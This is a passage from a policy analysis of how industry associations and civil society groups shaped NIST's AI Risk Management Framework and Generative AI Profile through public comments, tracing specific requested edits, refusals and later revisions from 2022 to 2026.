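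BSA asked for consultation under Measure 1.3 to vary with the risk of the system. NIST instead wrote that organisations should consult users, outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Companies set their own risk tolerance, so a lender that is comfortable with a lot of risk could decide to consult very few people, even about a system that could do serious harm.

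Version 1.0 also contains some protection for outsiders. Measure 1.3 still lists affected communities separately from people outside the team, so consulting the fraud department does not count as consulting them. Under a new outcome, Measure 3.3, end users and affected communities should have ways to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions. An appeal would probably be more useful to the rejected applicant than a consultation.

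### Requests from outside industry

Other commenters wanted a more demanding framework. UC Berkeley objected that the second draft had narrowed two outcomes to the "most significant risks", which might lead organisations to ignore smaller risks that were easy to fix. NIST restored the wider scope in Measure 1.1, where organisations now start with the most significant risks. It kept the narrower scope in Manage 1.3, which covers responses only to high-priority risks.

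The Berkeley researchers also pointed out that asking for evidence that a "deployed product" is safe could imply that testing may wait until after release. They suggested "to be deployed" instead, and NIST made the change. NIST also adopted their sentence about tracking emergent risks almost word for word and, at their request, added "abuse or misuse" to a passage on security.

The effect of the ACLU's request for fuller guidance on whether to build or deploy AI at all is harder to trace. Version 1.0 recommends considering "non-AI" alternatives, while the second draft mentioned only alternatives. The added word fits the ACLU's position, but it is weak evidence that the request led to the change.

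Even a single company, the technology consultancy Avanade, could change the text. It suggested specifying that a passage on metrics meant *risk* metrics, and version 1.0 does so. NIST seems to have been receptive to precise edits whoever sent them, which makes it less likely that BSA's and ITI's successes came from special access. The edits differed in effect, though. Berkeley's change brought safety testing forward, while BSA's changes gave companies more discretion over whom to consult.

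### The requests NIST refused

ITI's most persistent request was for a fifth core function, Respond, which it made in its comments on the concept paper and both drafts. It wanted companies to have a separate plan for incidents such as security breaches or a model that gradually becomes less accurate. ITI compared this with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which separates Respond from Recover because the two involve different people and processes. It feared that companies would overlook incident planning if it remained part of the Manage function.

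ITI weakened its own case by also asking NIST to follow ISO standards. It explained in the same letter that Manage corresponds to what ISO calls risk treatment, and that ISO includes response as part of risk treatment. Keeping response under Manage was therefore consistent with ISO standards.

NIST kept four functions rather than adopt the structure ITI wanted, but it added much of the guidance ITI had asked for to the Manage function. Manage's fourth category now covers "response and recovery", along with communication plans. Manage 2.3 deals with responding to previously unknown risks. Manage 4.3 deals with tracking and recovering from incidents and errors, and recommends telling affected communities about incidents. Under this recommendation, if the credit model started rejecting everyone from one neighbourhood, the lender should tell the people affected as well as repair the model.

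In its request for information, NIST asked how far the framework should cover governance issues such as the make-up of development teams, monitoring, and ways for people to complain and obtain redress. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) advised leaving all of these out of the first version and listing them in a roadmap for later work, because the framework already had so many risks to cover.

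NIST included a Govern function in the concept paper three months later. BSA supported it and agreed that governance should be both a separate function and part of the others. ITI had also accepted the function by April 2022, and in September it wanted to add an outcome to it. Version 1.0 covers all three topics that ITI had wanted to postpone, but its coverage of one may shrink. NIST is revising the framework after the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, the subject of Govern 3.

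In January 2022 BSA asked NIST to add a category on impact assessments to the Govern function. These are documented reviews of how a particular system may affect people, and BSA had built its own framework around them. In April it added the good argument that organisations that assessed only characteristics such as accuracy and reliability might examine a system without considering its effects on people.

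NIST moved towards BSA's position in the second draft and then partly back. The second draft described impact assessments as helpful and based the first category of Manage on them, which BSA praised. In version 1.0, NIST still calls them helpful, and its introduction to Govern mentions processes to "assess potential impacts". But none of the six Govern categories is about impact assessments, and the first category of Manage now refers only to "assessments". Under Map 5.1, the lender should still document how likely and how serious each effect of its credit model would be, but it can do that without producing a separate impact assessment.

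## Comments on generative AI guidance since 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to produce a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI (systems that create text, images, audio and other content). NIST published a draft of this companion, the Generative AI Profile, in April 2024 and the final version that July.

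The associations commented once before NIST had written anything and again on the draft. The later letters are better evidence of influence because they object to particular passages that NIST then changed or kept.

### How the profile extends the AI RMF

A profile applies the AI RMF's functions and subcategories to one setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile begins with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Two of these are easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a system presents confidently. The other ten cover hateful or dangerous content, privacy, environmental impacts, bias, unhealthy reliance on AI, misinformation, information security, intellectual property, abusive imagery, and third-party components. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced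 future systems.

NIST then lists suggested actions in tables, arranged by AI RMF subcategory, and tags each action with the risks it addresses. The actions are more specific than the AI RMF itself. For example, Govern 4.3 recommends that organisations have practices for testing AI, identifying incidents and sharing information. For this subcategory, the profile suggests setting minimum criteria for an incident report, such as the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected.

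NIST drew on a public working group as well as written comments. The group considered only governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where content came from and how it was altered), so most of the actions in the guidance concern those four subjects.

### Comments before there was a draft

NIST published a request for information in December 2023, with comments due on 2 February 2024. NIST lists 242 entries in response, more than twice as many as for its 2021 request. CCIA, which was missing from the three earlier lists, is on this one.

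The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other associations had asked for 60 more days but did not get them. The Chamber's *240202 Comments RFI Artificial Intelligence NIST* (2024) warned that the short deadline could lead to "potentially inferior rules". NIST was writing guidance rather than rules, but the Chamber's wording suggests that it expected others to treat the guidance as rules.

CTA's *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology’s Request for Information* (2024) contains the most direct request that the profile stay voluntary. CTA did not want it to become an "explicit (or implicit) mandate" to assess risks, and worried that regulators in different sectors would apply the same general guideline differently.

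ITI (2024) identified a more concrete way for voluntary guidance to become binding. The executive order separately required developers of certain large models to give the Commerce Department the results of their red-teaming, which means attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave to find its flaws. ITI reasoned that this would make red-teaming "de facto mandatory" for those companies. It asked NIST to keep its red-teaming advice flexible so that companies would not be stuck with methods that quickly went out of date.

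The associations disagreed about who should do red-teaming. CCIA thought organisations of any size could do it, and that no one should build an AI system they couldn't red-team themselves or through a consultant. BSA (2024) thought the cost made red-teaming most appropriate for systems that pose significant risks, and wanted NIST to accept internal testing. CCIA opposed checklists, arguing that real attackers don't use them. It also wanted NIST to define "red-teaming" better, because companies use the term both for finding security holes and for provoking harmful output.

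ITI asked NIST to set out the risks unique to generative AI and the outcomes organisations should achieve in managing them. CTA sorted the risks into those from inputs, such as an employee typing confidential information into a chatbot, and those from outputs, such as false or defamatory text. The Chamber wanted NIST to deal with risks sector by sector and to make allowances for businesses with fewer resources.

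As in 2022, ITI and BSA addressed how to divide work between developers and deployers. ITI wrote that developers should be responsible for risks in the model, and deployers for risks in a particular use if developers have given them enough information. BSA likewise wrote that the developer of a high-risk system should provide what a deployer reasonably needs for an impact assessment. Sharing this information partly answers the objection that only the developer knows how it trained the model.

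The Chamber and CTA both asked, in almost identical sentences, how far deployers could rely on red-teaming by their vendors. As in 2022, this may have been one request submitted twice.

### Models and their uses

CTA wanted NIST to write its guidance around particular uses of generative AI, rather than give general guidance for models "without use context". For example, the lender from the earlier examples might buy access to a language model and use it both to draft advertisements and to summarise loan applications. A confabulated sentence in an advertisement would be embarrassing, but someone would probably catch it, while a confabulated debt in a summary could lead the lender to refuse the applicant a loan.

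Under guidance about the model, its developer would measure and publish how often it confabulates, while under guidance about the use, the lender would check each summary against the application before anyone makes a decision. CTA is right that the model's error rate alone does not show how much harm the errors will do. Its example compared AI in self-driving cars with generative AI that writes shopping lists.

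The argument works less well for dangers that don't depend on what the deployer intends. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous if the wrong person uses it, whether the lender bought it for advertisements or for loans. The lender is also poorly placed to test for this. CTA seems to have recognised the problem, because it welcomed further guidance on evaluating specific models for knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons. CCIA admitted that its members lacked expertise in that kind of evaluation.

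NIST didn't choose between the two approaches. It wrote in the final profile that risks can arise in a model or system, in a particular application, or across society, and that the remedies may differ.

### Comments on the April draft

The Federal Register (2024) published NIST's request for comments on the draft profile and three related documents, with comments due by 2 June 2024. NIST's list of comments on the profile has 82 entries, including BSA, ITI, CTA, CTIA and ACT but not the Chamber or CCIA. ITI does not appear to have posted its letter publicly.

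The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies in publishing, education technology, financial information and software, sent an especially detailed response. SIIA (2024) praised the draft as a strong foundation but objected to how NIST had ranked the actions. NIST had marked some actions "foundational" and described them as "the minimum set of actions to be taken". SIIA counted more than 315 of these foundational actions.

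The document listed over 315 steps, too many for a small company to treat as a minimum. Although the steps were voluntary, a lawyer suing the company could have asked why it had skipped any of them. SIIA asked NIST to say that not every action was necessary for every system, to help organisations set priorities, and to consider the burden on smaller firms.

SIIA also thought many actions were addressed to the wrong companies. A system's designer can't monitor everything customers do with it, and a deployer can't document training data it has never seen. SIIA wanted NIST to specify who should carry out each action.

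SIIA also objected to some of the actions themselves. The draft recommended sharing data, publicly or privately, so that others could reproduce results. SIIA replied that this could create a security risk and expose valuable intellectual property. It thought third-party audits were too undeveloped to be "must have" actions, and in an appendix it listed dozens more actions that it wanted NIST to refine.

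BSA (2024) summarised its requests in six points. Like SIIA, it asked NIST to match the recommended practices to each organisation's role and to revise its advice on independent audits. It also wanted NIST to tailor red-teaming to the circumstances, change the trigger for impact assessments, acknowledge the privacy problems of keeping documents for a long time, and enable the full legal use of data for training, including copyrighted and personal data.

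### From the draft to the final text

NIST kept twelve risks but made the list of actions much shorter. The draft figures below come from SIIA's count and from the action numbers it cited. NIST numbers the actions under each subcategory in sequence, so a reference to a fifteenth action means there were at least fifteen. The final total comes from the online summary *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework*.

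| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 12 | 12 |
| Suggested actions | More than 315 | More than 200 |
| Govern 1.2, on building trustworthiness into policies | At least 7 | 2 |
| Govern 1.5, on monitoring and review | At least 7 | 3 |
| Govern 6.1, on risks from third parties | At least 15 | 10 |

NIST also dropped the "foundational" label from the final profile. It explains each column of the action tables without mentioning a minimum set, and states that not every action applies to every organisation. SIIA wanted this change, though many of the other 81 commenters may have made the same complaint.

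NIST did less to address SIIA's related request for help setting priorities. It gave the sensible but general suggestion that organisations might put their resources where harm is most likely and most severe. A small company no longer has to explain why it skipped a "minimum" action, but it has less guidance on where to start.

NIST's final text matches SIIA's wording most closely on how to judge the risk of a particular system. SIIA proposed considering features such as the system's architecture, training mechanism, training libraries and applications, and how much access outsiders have to the model. The final text lists "architecture, training mechanisms and libraries", levels of access and the context of use, and says organisations may tailor their measurements to these factors. SIIA asked NIST to add this, so the draft probably had no such list.

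SIIA also wanted NIST to organise the risks under the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, instead of offering what looked like a separate scheme. NIST kept the separate list but linked every risk to at least one of the characteristics. Its links differed from SIIA's proposal, which would have dealt with environmental risks outside the seven characteristics, for instance, while NIST placed them under safety and under accountability and transparency.

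The final text has a compromise on audits. Under Govern 3.2, NIST recommends independent evaluations or assessments whose type and robustness are "proportional to the identified risks". SIIA had asked for an action with the same number to be revised, so this qualification may be new.

NIST refused the request about roles. The draft noted that actions relevant to developers might not be relevant to deployers, and the final version repeats this in slightly different words, leaving each organisation to work out which actions apply to it. NIST lists relevant tasks under each table, such as "AI Development" or "Governance and Oversight", but warns that not every task fits every action. The lender still has to decide which actions to take itself and which to expect from the company that sold it the model.

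BSA's point about privacy had no visible effect on the action it most obviously concerns. Under Govern 1.5, NIST still recommends a document retention policy to preserve the history of tests, and tags the action with information integrity and intellectual property but not data privacy.

BSA's first public response was more cautious than its welcome of the AI RMF. *BSA SVP of Global Policy Aaron Cooper Comments on NIST Generative AI* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that Cooper, a senior vice president, praised NIST's role in developing consensus methods but said BSA was still reviewing the document.

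### Civil society's objections

EPIC (2024) asked NIST to refine the profile's twelve risk categories and add a thirteenth, data degradation, which occurs when AI-generated content enters the data used to train later models. NIST did not add it, but did discuss "model collapse", the loss of variety in a model trained too heavily on synthetic data, as part of the risk of bias and homogenisation.

EPIC, a regular critic of the industry, also asked NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of those in the AI RMF. SIIA, an industry association, made a similar request, so the links NIST added between the twelve risks and the AI RMF cannot be credited to either group alone.

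Copyright also put BSA unexpectedly on the same side as Public Knowledge, a non-profit that campaigns on technology and intellectual property policy. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) wanted NIST to state that companies could manage copyright risk by assessing whether their use of a work was fair use, and to remove a passage that might imply a right to payment for journalism. The final version ties copyright risk to uses that are not fair use and does not mention journalism. BSA would have welcomed both changes, but the American music industry's associations, which filed their own joint comment, probably would not have.

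Garcia's broader argument, which is more awkward for the software industry, is that companies already have strong reasons to manage copyright risk, because infringement is illegal and the damages are fairly predictable. They have much less reason to address biased or misleading output, which mainly harms other people. If that is right, voluntary guidance has the most to add where companies have the least incentive to follow it, and making the guidance more flexible would not change that incentive.

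Both sides were sceptical of technical fixes for fake content. CCIA doubted that watermarking, which embeds a hidden or visible signal in AI-generated material, would be a complete solution, and EPIC warned NIST about the limits of labelling. Garcia added that provenance records can expose sensitive information about the content's creators.

### After the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This ended both the instruction under which NIST had written the profile and the reporting requirement that ITI had feared would make red-teaming mandatory in practice. The profile remained in place as voluntary guidance, and Texas has since given companies a legal incentive to follow it.

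In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST applies the same instruction to its generative AI profile, it will have to rewrite at least the descriptions of the information integrity and environmental impact risks. As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a revised version of either document.

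The associations were not responsible for this revision. In their 2024 letters, CCIA, ITI, CTA, the Chamber and SIIA did not ask NIST to drop those subjects. ITI called misinformation a well-documented risk, and BSA wanted red teams to look for bias.

Trade associations have continued to comment on NIST's AI guidance. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies its cybersecurity framework, rather than the AI RMF, to AI. Comments were due on 30 January 2026, and the ITI comments that the press reported in February were probably a response to this draft. The Chamber wrote to NIST about draft standards during 2025, and in March 2026 CCIA filed comments on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

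The associations' main requests hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. They still wanted NIST to distinguish developers from deployers, concentrate on high-risk systems, accept internal reviews and follow international standards, which by then included ISO 42001. ITI had earlier wanted to postpone several governance topics, but it now called the Govern function "particularly useful" and asked NIST to keep it for generative AI.
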